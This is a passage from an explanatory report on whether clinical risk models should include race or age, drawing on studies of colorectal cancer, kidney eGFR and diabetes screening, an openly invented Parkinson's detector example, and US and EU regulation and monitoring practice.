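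In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), the economist Charles Manski treats race as one more observable fact about a patient that may improve a prediction. Like Dockès and colleagues, he argues that a useful predictor need not be a cause of the illness. A doctor who knows the correct risk for each group can always choose to treat everyone alike, so the extra information can't lead to worse decisions on average if the doctor uses it well.

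In *What is the general Welfare?* (2025), Manski lists four common objections to using race: that it is a social rather than biological concept, that no causal link to the illness has been established, that its use may worsen inequities, and that it offends many people. The first two have little bearing on accuracy, because a social category can still predict who falls ill. Whether using race worsens inequities depends on the model. Manski accepts that offence is a harm, but suggests that patients might tolerate it if the health benefit were large enough.

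The weak point in Manski's argument is its starting assumption that the risk estimates are accurate for the patient in question. That assumption fails if a team derived them from clinic patients and young internet volunteers.

### All features against causal features

A large experiment suggests that, in many datasets, discarding informative variables does more harm than keeping unstable ones. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the idea that models built only on causes of an outcome should transfer better, because causal relations are more stable than other correlations.

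They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They split each dataset along a natural division, such as race, so they could train on one part and test on another. For each task they made a short list of features that almost certainly influence the outcome and a longer list of features that plausibly do. They trained about 42,000 models of many kinds, using the short list, the longer list or all the features, and chose among them using only data like the training data.

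The models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks on both familiar and new data. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less from familiar to new data than that of the strictly causal models. The causal models' accuracy fell less in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome for nearly everyone.

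Five of the datasets included features that the outcome affects, such as high blood pressure in people with diabetes. Adding these to the causal features improved accuracy on new data in all five. This counts against van Amsterdam's suggestion that developers should use only causes or only effects where possible, although van Amsterdam analysed calibration and AUROC, not accuracy.

In two tasks based on intensive-care records, the strict causal list had five features and the full set had 7,491, so the causal models started with far less information. The experiment also did not test the effect of demographic variables. In the diabetes task, even the smallest model used them, since the strict causal list consisted of sex, education, marital status and former smoking.

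The results provide little evidence about recruitment artefacts, because none of the tasks compared patients from clinics with controls recruited separately. In the diabetes task, for example, everyone answered the same health survey, and the training and test groups differed by race. Anything unusual about who answers such surveys would probably affect both groups.

Nastl and Hardt explain that if two populations differ only in how common each kind of person is, the best classifier for one is also the best for the other. Recruiting controls who are too young breaks this condition because it changes the odds of disease at each age, as the selection formula showed. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy on new data only when the shift was strong. Similarly, age helps in the worked example until the age gap between patients and others falls from 15 years to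 about five.

Salaudeen et al. (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, find that benchmarks, like hidden competition data, expose misleading correlations only if they reverse or become much weaker in the test data. Nastl and Hardt's findings are therefore good evidence for keeping variables when a model moves between populations sampled in the same way, but they offer little support for keeping age in the hypothetical Parkinson's detector.

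### Predictions that got worse without race

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) studied 4,230 people who had surgery for bowel cancer in one Californian health system. It compared a model that ignored race and ethnicity with one that included them and let their effect vary with cancer stage. The table shows the errors when doctors treat a predicted three-year risk above 5% as high.

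| Group | Cancer returned within 3 years | Recurrences missed, without race | Recurrences missed, with race | False alarms, without race | False alarms, with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.5% | 3.1% | 7.9% | 69.1% | 64.1% |
| Black | 13.8% | 8.3% | 7.0% | 65.0% | 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 13.0% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 12.5% | 10.0% | 1.6% | 64.4% | 81.9% |

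Without race, the model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among White patients. Its predictions for Black patients also varied too little, with a calibration slope of 1.51, where 1 is ideal. Including race brought the slope to 1.09. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race could lead to inadequate follow-up for minority patients.

However, including race mostly moved the errors from one group to another. The overall AUROC was 0.75 with or without race. By the rates in the table, the model with race missed about ten more recurrences among White patients and about nine fewer among everyone else. Khor and colleagues also calculated net benefit, which weighs the recurrences found against the unnecessary tests. Net benefit was slightly higher without race overall (65.4% of the maximum, against 64.6% with race) and was also higher without race for White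 and Black patients, but it was higher with race for the other two groups. For Hispanic patients, following up everyone would have had a higher net benefit than using either model.

More elaborate uses of race did worse. Fitting a separate model to each group lowered the overall AUROC to 0.73, probably because some groups were small. Khor and colleagues cross-validated all their models within the same health system, so the results don't show whether the race terms would work for patients elsewhere.

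*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (2025) reports a similar redistribution. The model was well calibrated for every group when it included race and ethnicity. Without them, it overestimated risk in some groups and underestimated it in others. The version with these variables flagged more of the Black and Hispanic women who later developed advanced cancer, and fewer of the Asian and White women who did.

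### When the same answer means different things

A demographic variable can improve predictions when groups differ in the accuracy of their medical records, as well as when they differ in disease rates. Suppose a family history of cancer doubles a person's risk from 1% to 2%. One group's records are accurate, but in a second group, half of the people recorded as having a family history don't have one. A positive record then means a risk of 2% in the first group and 1.5% in the second. A model without the group variable has to use one figure for both, so it underestimates the risk in the first group and overestimates it in the second. Records can also miss a real family history, so a blank entry is less reassuring where doctors often don't ask.

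*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) looked for this effect among 77,836 Black and White adults in the south-eastern United States. Black participants were less likely to report a family history of bowel cancer (5.9% against 8.4%) and more likely to say they didn't know, although more of them developed the disease. Among White participants, a reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of developing bowel cancer within ten years. Among Black participants the odds ratio was 0.98 (0.72–1.29), so a reported history was almost no help in predicting the disease.

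A model without race gave family history an odds ratio of 1.26 for everyone, which was too low for White participants and probably too high for Black ones. Zink and colleagues added race and allowed the effect of family history to depend on it. On a held-out half of the data, the overall AUROC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613, but calibration improved for both groups. The share of Black people in the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more of them would probably be sent for screening if race were included.

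Zink and colleagues consider underreporting by Black participants an important cause of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain the difference by itself. Suppose 8.4% of Black participants had a family history, the rate White participants reported, but only 5.9% reported one. Fewer than 3% of those reporting none would actually have one, and the ratio of 1.74 would fall only to about 1.71. Mistaken reports of a family history would weaken the association more, as would a real difference between the groups in how much family history matters. A model can use the difference even if nobody knows its cause, but a team that doesn't know the cause can't be sure the difference will persist in another clinic.

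Most of the change in who counted as high-risk must also have come from the model giving Black participants without a reported family history 1.38 times the odds of White ones. This difference applied to nearly everyone. Only about 7% of participants reported a family history, so its interaction with race affected few people directly.

*Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* offers weak support from another dataset. Its model for White patients included family history, with an odds ratio of 1.83, while its model for Black patients did not. The support is weak because the odds ratio's lower confidence limit was 1.01, and a variable can drop out of a model because the sample is small.

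### How many decisions change

Better calibration helps patients only if it changes what doctors do. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, using data on about 18,000 American adults. Among Asian patients with a 1% predicted risk of diabetes from a model that didn't use race, about 2% had the disease. But adding race to the model left the screening recommendation unchanged for 84% of Asian patients and 93% to 97% of patients in the other groups.

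The changes that did occur were worth little, because they affected people close to the threshold. Coots and colleagues set the benefit of finding a case of diabetes at 70 times the cost of a screening test, so the net value of screening someone with risk p is 70p − 1, which is zero at a risk of 1.4%. An Asian patient with a true risk of 2% who misses screening because the model predicts 1% loses 0.4 of the cost of a test. Including race in the model was worth an average of 0.015 of the cost of a test per person, or $1.50 if a test costs $100. It was worth about five times as much for Asian patients.

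*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to three other diseases. In the table, one unit of net benefit equals treating or screening one more person who has the disease, with no downside.

| Decision | Risk threshold | Same decision with or without race | Net benefit per 10,000 people, without race | Gain from including race |
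|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statins for cardiovascular disease | 7.5% | 98% | 388 | 2.0 |
| Preventive drugs for breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 11 | 0.49 |
| CT screening for lung cancer | 2.0% | 95% | 158 | 1.76 |

The gains are much larger when treatment is scarce, because the cutoff then depends on capacity and people just below it may benefit a lot from treatment. If only those with a cardiovascular risk above 12% could have statins, including race would raise the net benefit for Black patients by about 80 per 10,000, from a baseline of 533. Omitting a variable therefore matters more in a model that ranks patients for a limited number of places, as the Chagas models did, than in one that informs a conversation between a doctor and a patient.

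These figures assume that the models with race are accurate. If doctors diagnose a disease more readily in one group, a model with race will learn that difference in diagnosis as a difference in risk, and including race could make predictions worse. The gains from including race may also be overstated, because Coots and colleagues made the versions without race by averaging each person's predictions across racial groups. A model retrained without race could use other inputs to recover some of the lost accuracy.

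### The kidney equation without race

The best-known case of removing race from a medical formula is the estimate of glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the rate at which the kidneys filter blood. GFR is difficult to measure directly, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) traces the race term to an equation published in 1999. The stated reason for including the term was that Black people have more muscle on average, which the 2026 paper calls a misconception without evidence.

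The race term raised kidney function estimates for Black patients by about 16%, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025). This could delay a diagnosis or a place on the transplant list. In the United States, a patient not yet on dialysis starts accumulating waiting time for a kidney when the estimate falls to about 20. With the race term, a Black patient who would otherwise have scored 20 would have received an estimate of about 23.

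In 2020 two American kidney organisations set up a task force, which considered accuracy as well as factors such as the availability of tests and the consequences for care. It recommended that all American laboratories immediately adopt a new equation without race, as described in *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*. The main evidence came from a 2021 paper by Inker, Eneanya and colleagues. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* tested several equations on 4,050 people from 12 studies that were not used to develop the equations. The table gives median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

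| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Creatinine, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine and cystatin C, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |

The race term transferred imperfectly, adding about 11 to the estimates for Black participants when about 7.6 would have equalized the two groups' errors. Even so, accuracy was more equal between the groups with the term than without it. Refitting the equation without race divided the error between the groups but did not reduce the difference between them.

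The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function, while the refitted one underestimates it and overestimates other people's. According to *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, nationwide use of the refitted equation would move a projected 584,000 Black adults to more advanced stages of kidney disease and send 41,800 more people to specialists. Some would benefit from earlier care, but others would receive a more serious diagnosis than their kidney function warranted.

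Measuring cystatin C, a blood protein that also indicates kidney function, can avoid this trade-off. Inker and colleagues found that equations using both cystatin C and creatinine, without race, were more accurate than the new creatinine equation and had smaller differences between groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a systematic review, describes a separate study in which dropping race from creatinine equations caused systematic errors, even after the researchers accounted for other influences on creatinine. Race made no difference to the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C in that study.

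*Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* (2025) found the refitted creatinine equation significantly more accurate than the old one in both Black and White people. Inker and colleagues had earlier found that its errors were about the same size as the old equation's in Black participants and larger in everyone else, so the two studies disagree most clearly about White patients.

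The effect on transplants is easier to see. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the national transplant network banned formulas with a race term in July 2022. From January 2023, the network also backdated the waiting time of Black candidates whom the old formula had held back. HealthDay, citing a study by Khazanchi and colleagues published in March 2026, reports that 21,119 people had gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time by June 2025. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, though The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the rate levelled off after the initial rise. This shows that the old formula had deprived patients of waiting time and that restoring it helped them. The extra transplants came from a change in the queue, so they don't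 measure the new equation's accuracy.

### Conditions for keeping a variable

In the studies where including race improved calibration, people with and without the outcome entered the data by the same route. Khor and colleagues followed everyone who had the operation, and Zink and colleagues enrolled people before anyone knew who would develop cancer. The difference in risk between racial groups therefore did not come from recruiting cases in one place and controls in another. A team whose cases and controls entered by different routes can still use age if it corrects the coefficient as described earlier.

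The recorded outcome also has to mean the same thing in each group. If one group's cancers go undiagnosed more often, a model that includes race will underestimate that group's risk. But if the input data are worse for one group, that is a reason to include the variable, as long as the clinic's records have the same faults as the training data.

Each group must include enough people to estimate what the variable adds. Zink and colleagues could estimate one interaction from tens of thousands of people, whereas Khor and colleagues fitted separate models to a few hundred people, and these did worse than one shared model. The variable should also provide information that the team can't measure more directly. Race improved the creatinine equation's agreement between groups, but it added little once cystatin C was measured.

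Finally, the relation has to hold reasonably well among the new patients, which few of these studies checked. Inker and colleagues did, and found a race term that was too large but closer to the right value than zero would have been. All their equations included age and sex, as did both models that Zink and colleagues compared, so neither study shows the effect of leaving those variables out.

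## How do practitioners decide whether to use one?

A team can keep a demographic variable, drop it, or refit its weight for the patients the model will serve. The procedure below turns the earlier findings into steps for making that choice. It is not an official standard, and the figures in the worked case were calculated for this report from the invented Parkinson's detector.

### From the target population to the age gap

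The team first writes down who the patients will be, when doctors will use the model and what will happen after a high score. "Adults with possible Parkinson's" is too vague, because it covers both people referred with a tremor and people who answer a screening invitation. The description should also state whether the clinic will rank all its patients together or set a separate cutoff for each age, because a wrong age weight can misrank patients of different ages but can't change the order of patients of the same age.

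The team then works out why the variable predicts the diagnosis. It can trace how a typical patient and a typical control entered the dataset, from first contact to final label. In the running example, the patient came from a neurology clinic and the control from an online advertisement, so the team should assume that recruitment distorted the age weight unless it can show otherwise. If everyone had been recruited the same way and diagnosed later, the team could trust the weight more.

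Even a real risk factor can lead to wrong predictions if the clinic records it differently from the training data. The team should check the units, the categories, who enters the value and how the software handles blanks. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), from the American hospital Cincinnati Children's, reports that a third of the images in a study of more than 200 public datasets had no age information. A clinic with similar gaps needs a version of the model that works without age, even if the team decides to use age for the other patients.

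Next, the team turns to the audits described earlier, especially the demographic baseline and the score on a matched test set. To predict the effect in the clinic, the team also needs to know the age gap there.

Practitioners can estimate that gap from ages and final diagnoses alone, without voice recordings. A clinic can get these from last year's patient list. A screening programme can combine a disease registry with census data, as long as both cover the ages it will invite. Registries omit people with undiagnosed disease, whom the programme is trying to find, so the true gap may differ from the estimate.

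A sample can be too small to settle the decision. Suppose a clinic's records show a gap of 0.3. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes the break-even gap of 0.535 calculated earlier. With 200 in each group, it runs from 0.1 to 0.5, entirely below the break-even gap, so the team can be fairly confident that the trained age weight would make the ranking worse.

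### The same detector in two places

The table applies the procedure to a tremor clinic and a screening programme. As before, the voice signal has a strength of 1, the model learned an age weight of 1.5, and ages in each group have a standard deviation of 10 years.

| | Tremor clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age with Parkinson's | 71 | 73 |
| Mean age without it | 68 | 61 |
| Age gap | 0.3 | 1.2 |
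| AUROC, trained age weight | 0.715 | 0.864 |
| AUROC, age dropped | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| AUROC, age weight refitted | 0.770 | 0.865 |

In the clinic, the team should not keep the trained weight for age. Refitting it gives the best ranking, but beats dropping age by only 0.010. A team with few local records could reasonably drop age and avoid maintaining the weight.

In the screening programme, dropping age would reduce performance by 0.104. The model ranks people almost as well with the trained age weight as with a refitted one, but refitting improves calibration. The correct weight is 1.2, so the trained weight overstates the odds ratio for disease between a 75-year-old and a 55-year-old with the same voice by a factor of 1.8. In both places, the team must also correct the predicted risks for the local disease rate.

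With a real model, the team should retrain after dropping age and repeat the matched test, in case the network is estimating age from the voice. When several voice features change with age, the team can't calculate the new weight from the age gap alone and has to refit the model on patients from the target population or correct for how the study selected its participants.

### When the age gap is unknown

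A team that can't measure the gap can often estimate a plausible range for it. Dropping age gives a better ranking than keeping it at its trained weight if the whole range is below 0.535, and a worse one if the whole range is above. Ages from a similar clinic may be enough to show which case applies.

Suppose instead that the gap could be anything from 0 to 1.2. Compared with a refitted model, keeping the trained weight could then lose up to 0.108 in AUROC, and dropping age could lose up to 0.105. A smaller weight of 0.5 would lose at most about 0.024, giving an AUROC of 0.736 with no gap and 0.844 with a gap of 1.2.

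That compromise works better for ranking patients than for predicting their risks, which would still be wrong at most ages. If doctors will act on the risk itself, it is safer to release the model without age, collect ages and diagnoses from the first few hundred patients, and then decide whether to add age. The team would still need to check separately that the voice signal works in the new population.

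### Competition entrants and clinical developers

A competition entrant has different incentives. Suppose the organisers hold out a random part of the invented dataset and rank the entries on it. The model with age scores 0.899 and the model without it scores 0.760, so an entrant who drops age will lose to one who keeps it, even though the winning model would do worse in the tremor clinic.

An entrant who doesn't know where the hidden data came from has to guess. If the hidden data either were recruited the same way as the training data or have no age gap, keeping age as a feature gives the higher expected AUROC when the chance of shared recruitment is above about 44%. Prizes encourage even more risk, because when only the top few places earn money, an entry that could finish first or fortieth may be worth more than one sure to finish tenth.

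Organisers can change this incentive through their choice of test data, as the Parkinson's DREAM Challenge organisers did when they minimised the age difference. Entrants can help by publishing their models' scores on the hidden test data with and without age, which would let anyone adapting the winning model see how much of its score came from demographics.

The developer of a clinical tool is responsible for its errors after release, but may be rewarded for a high offline score. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been tested on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde attributes this partly to misaligned financial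 incentives and an approval route that relies on comparison with earlier devices.

Hospitals can do some of the checking when they buy a model. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes advice to ask vendors whether the validation population resembles the hospital's own and who was excluded. If the model uses age, the buyer should also ask for the demographic baseline and the model's score without age.

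The research group MIT Critical Data has also proposed prospective studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, according to AuntMinnie. A study of 500 could test the detector fairly well in a tremor clinic where half the patients have Parkinson's, since it would include 250 cases, but it would include only two or three cases in a screening population where 0.5% of people have the disease.

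### Why race needs more justification than age

In *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told health providers that race is "more suspect" as an input than age. It wrote that age is more likely to have a clinical purpose backed by evidence.

Practitioners have statistical reasons to treat age and race differently. Ageing changes the body directly, and a date of birth means the same thing in every hospital. Race is a social category, and its links to disease depend partly on income, environment and access to care, which vary between places. The race recorded for a patient can also depend on who fills in the form.

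Mistakes involving race can also add to existing disadvantages, as the old kidney equation did for Black patients who needed transplants.

Others argue that leaving race out can harm the same patients, as the bowel cancer studies described earlier suggest. The office recommends replacing the old kidney equation with one that does not adjust for race, although this can make the errors less equal between groups.

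Age can be a harmful input too. Some commenters on the federal rule described below argued that emergency triage flowcharts are too often biased against older people. Age may also stand in for frailty, which a doctor could assess directly.

It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before using race than before using age, without banning race. A team should show that race improves decisions in the target population, since a slightly higher AUROC may change very few decisions. The team should also look for a direct measurement that could replace race, as cystatin C largely did for kidney function. For age, a reliable record and a good estimate of the age gap will often be enough.

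### The US rule on decision tools

The main American rule on demographic inputs is § 92.210, part of the 2024 regulations under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. The text reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits discrimination through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also requires reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these traits, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

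The duties apply to hospitals, insurers and other organisations that use the tools and are covered by Section 1557. Most are covered because they receive federal health funding. The HHS Office for Civil Rights says a developer is covered only if it is also such an organisation. The rule applies to paper flowcharts and simple equations as well as AI, but not to scheduling or billing tools that don't affect clinical decisions.

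Using age or race as an input is not banned, and no particular test is required. In its 2025 letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights suggests asking vendors about inputs, letting staff override the tool and auditing its performance in real use. The office expects more from a large hospital than from a small practice, and considers whether the user has changed the tool or used it for something other than its intended purpose. A hospital that buys a detector validated for screening and uses it in a tremor clinic could therefore face closer scrutiny.

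The rule's duty to identify tools refers to inputs that *measure* race, age and the other characteristics, so it may not cover an X-ray network that has no demographic inputs but can recover race from the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a network. The office suggests testing whether a tool's output varies with its demographic measurements. This test would reveal the age weight in the Parkinson's detector, but it would not work on a network that estimates age from the voice, because that network has no age input to change.

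The rule was still in force in mid-2026. A federal court struck down its gender-identity provisions in October 2025, but not § 92.210, and HHS's *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions are still in force. The duties to identify and reduce risk have applied since May 2025. The letter about race and age came from the office's previous director, so the current leadership may apply the rule differently.

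In July 2026, HHS also ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which had covered practices with unequal effects by race even if nobody intended them. HHS will still consider statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of organisations that serve older people, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its protected categories partly from Title VI, so the change could affect how HHS treats tools with unequal effects. The change probably offers little protection to users of a model that takes race as an input, because such a model explicitly treats patients differently by race.

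### FDA expectations and subgroup results

The FDA regulates the devices themselves. Its main document on this subject, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a non-binding draft from January 2025. According to a copy published by the consultancy Innolitics, the draft covers collecting evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, adds that the draft refers to AUROC, sensitivity and subgroup analysis.

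A guidance agenda online in February 2026 placed the final version on the FDA's B-list, its lower-priority group. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027, so the final version may still be coming.

Subgroup AUROCs alone can miss an age shortcut. The next table shows the detector with its trained age weight and one cutoff for everyone. The cutoff flags 20% of 70-year-olds without Parkinson's.

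| Age | AUROC among people of this age | Share of people with Parkinson's flagged | Share of people without it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.760 | 9% | 1% |
| 70 | 0.760 | 56% | 20% |
| 80 | 0.760 | 95% | 74% |

The AUROC is the same at every age, yet the detector misses most 60-year-olds with the disease and flags most 80-year-olds without it. A developer should therefore report detection and false-alarm rates for each age group at the cutoff doctors will use.

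### European law and reporting standards

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats many AI diagnostic devices as high-risk. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and take account of the setting where the device will be used. Developers must also look for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Under strict conditions, the Act lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. A dataset of clinic patients and young internet volunteers would be hard to defend as representative of a tremor clinic's patients.

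The original timetable applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check which date is in force.

TRIPOD+AI, one of three relevant sets of voluntary standards, is a checklist published in 2024 for papers on clinical prediction models. Its items include reporting performance in key demographic subgroups and comparing the development and evaluation data. A paper could satisfy the checklist without reporting a demographic baseline, so a team should add one.

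PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge the quality of such models and their risk of bias. The original 2019 PROBAST tool already included a question about whether participants came from a suitable source, such as a cohort followed over time. Recruiting patients from clinics and controls through an advertisement would raise concern on that question. STANDING Together, also from 2025, recommends ways to document who is in a health dataset and to use the data without overlooking groups who may be at a disadvantage.

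### What validation studies report

*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 radiology AI products. Of these studies, 392 gave the number of patients by sex, age group or race, but only 77 also gave the product's performance in those groups.

Only 40 studies reported both the number of patients and the performance in each age group, and only eight did so for race. Neither newer studies nor manufacturer-funded studies were significantly more likely to report subgroup performance. One author searched for and selected the studies, so the exact counts may contain errors, but the shortage of subgroup reporting is too large for a few mistakes to explain.

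Walston and colleagues also calculated how far a product's detection rate in one group can fall below its overall rate. If a product detects 84% of all cases and 47% of cases are in women, it could detect as few as 66% of the cases in women. This would happen if every missed case were in a woman, which is unlikely but consistent with the overall figure. By the same formula, a product that detects 86% of all cases could miss every case in a group that accounts for 14% of them.

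Reporting is incomplete in other fields and countries too. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* found that 58.6% of papers from 2020 to 2023 in leading eye journals reported sex or gender, and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of 20 products approved in Japan had complete demographic information for its standalone performance study. For 16 of them, the published information gave only the number of cases.

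A hospital often can't get the ages it needs from published studies, so it has to ask the vendor or collect its own data. Even a study that reports everything may be too small to help. Walston and colleagues estimated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets had too few patients to compare a product's performance in men and women.

### Monitoring after deployment

Each time doctors use the model, the clinic should log the model version, the site, the recording device, the score and the doctor's decision. It should also log age and the other inputs exactly as the software received them, including blanks. Later, it should add the final diagnosis and how the doctor reached it.

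Some faults show up before any diagnoses arrive. A sudden rise in records with no age suggests a software problem, and a change in the average age may mean the clinic has started taking referrals from somewhere new.

Once diagnoses are available, the team can test the age weight by fitting a logistic regression with the model's predicted log-odds as a fixed term and age as an extra variable. If the age weight is right, the coefficient on age should be close to zero. In the tremor clinic, where the correct weight is 0.3, the coefficient would be about −1.2 if the model still used its trained weight of 1.5. If half the patients have Parkinson's, about 50 confirmed diagnoses would usually be enough to detect an error that large.

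Smaller errors take much longer to find. If the correct weight in the screening programme fell from 1.2 to 1.0, the team would need about 200 confirmed cases to have a good chance of noticing. At a disease rate of 0.5%, that means following about 40,000 people.

Monitoring can also make a bad age weight look justified. Suppose a clinic has no true age gap, 10% of its patients have Parkinson's, and only patients whom the model flags get a full examination. With the cutoff from the earlier table, the model flags older patients more often, so doctors confirm the disease mostly in older people. If the records count everyone else as healthy, the apparent age gap is about 6.5 years, which is above the break-even value for keeping age. The clinic can avoid this error by fully examining a random sample of patients with low scores and weighting their results to represent everyone who scored low.

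The team should agree on its responses before release. The following is one possible set:

| What the log shows | Response |
|---|---|
| Many more blank ages than in testing | Switch to the version without age and repair the data feed |
| A new site, referral route or age range | Estimate the age gap again before relying on age |
| An extra age coefficient clearly different from zero and large enough to change decisions | Refit the age weight |
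| Risks too high or too low by the same factor in the odds at every age | Correct for the disease rate and leave the age weight alone |
| A lower AUROC among people of the same age | Investigate the voice signal, since refitting age will not help |

McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, a law firm's guide, notes that the HHS civil rights office does not specify how often an organisation must assess a tool for bias, so the timing of these checks is largely up to users. It is better to repeat them after a set number of new diagnoses than at fixed intervals, because the precision of the age test depends on how many cases the clinic has confirmed.

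In the United States, a manufacturer can cover future refitting in a "predetermined change control plan". The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes these plans, which set out future changes to a device and the performance it must maintain. The manufacturer can change an approved device according to its plan without a further submission, provided the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final, non-binding guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. A plan for the Parkinson's detector could specify when to refit the age weight, which patients to use and how well the new version must perform in each age group before it replaces the old one.
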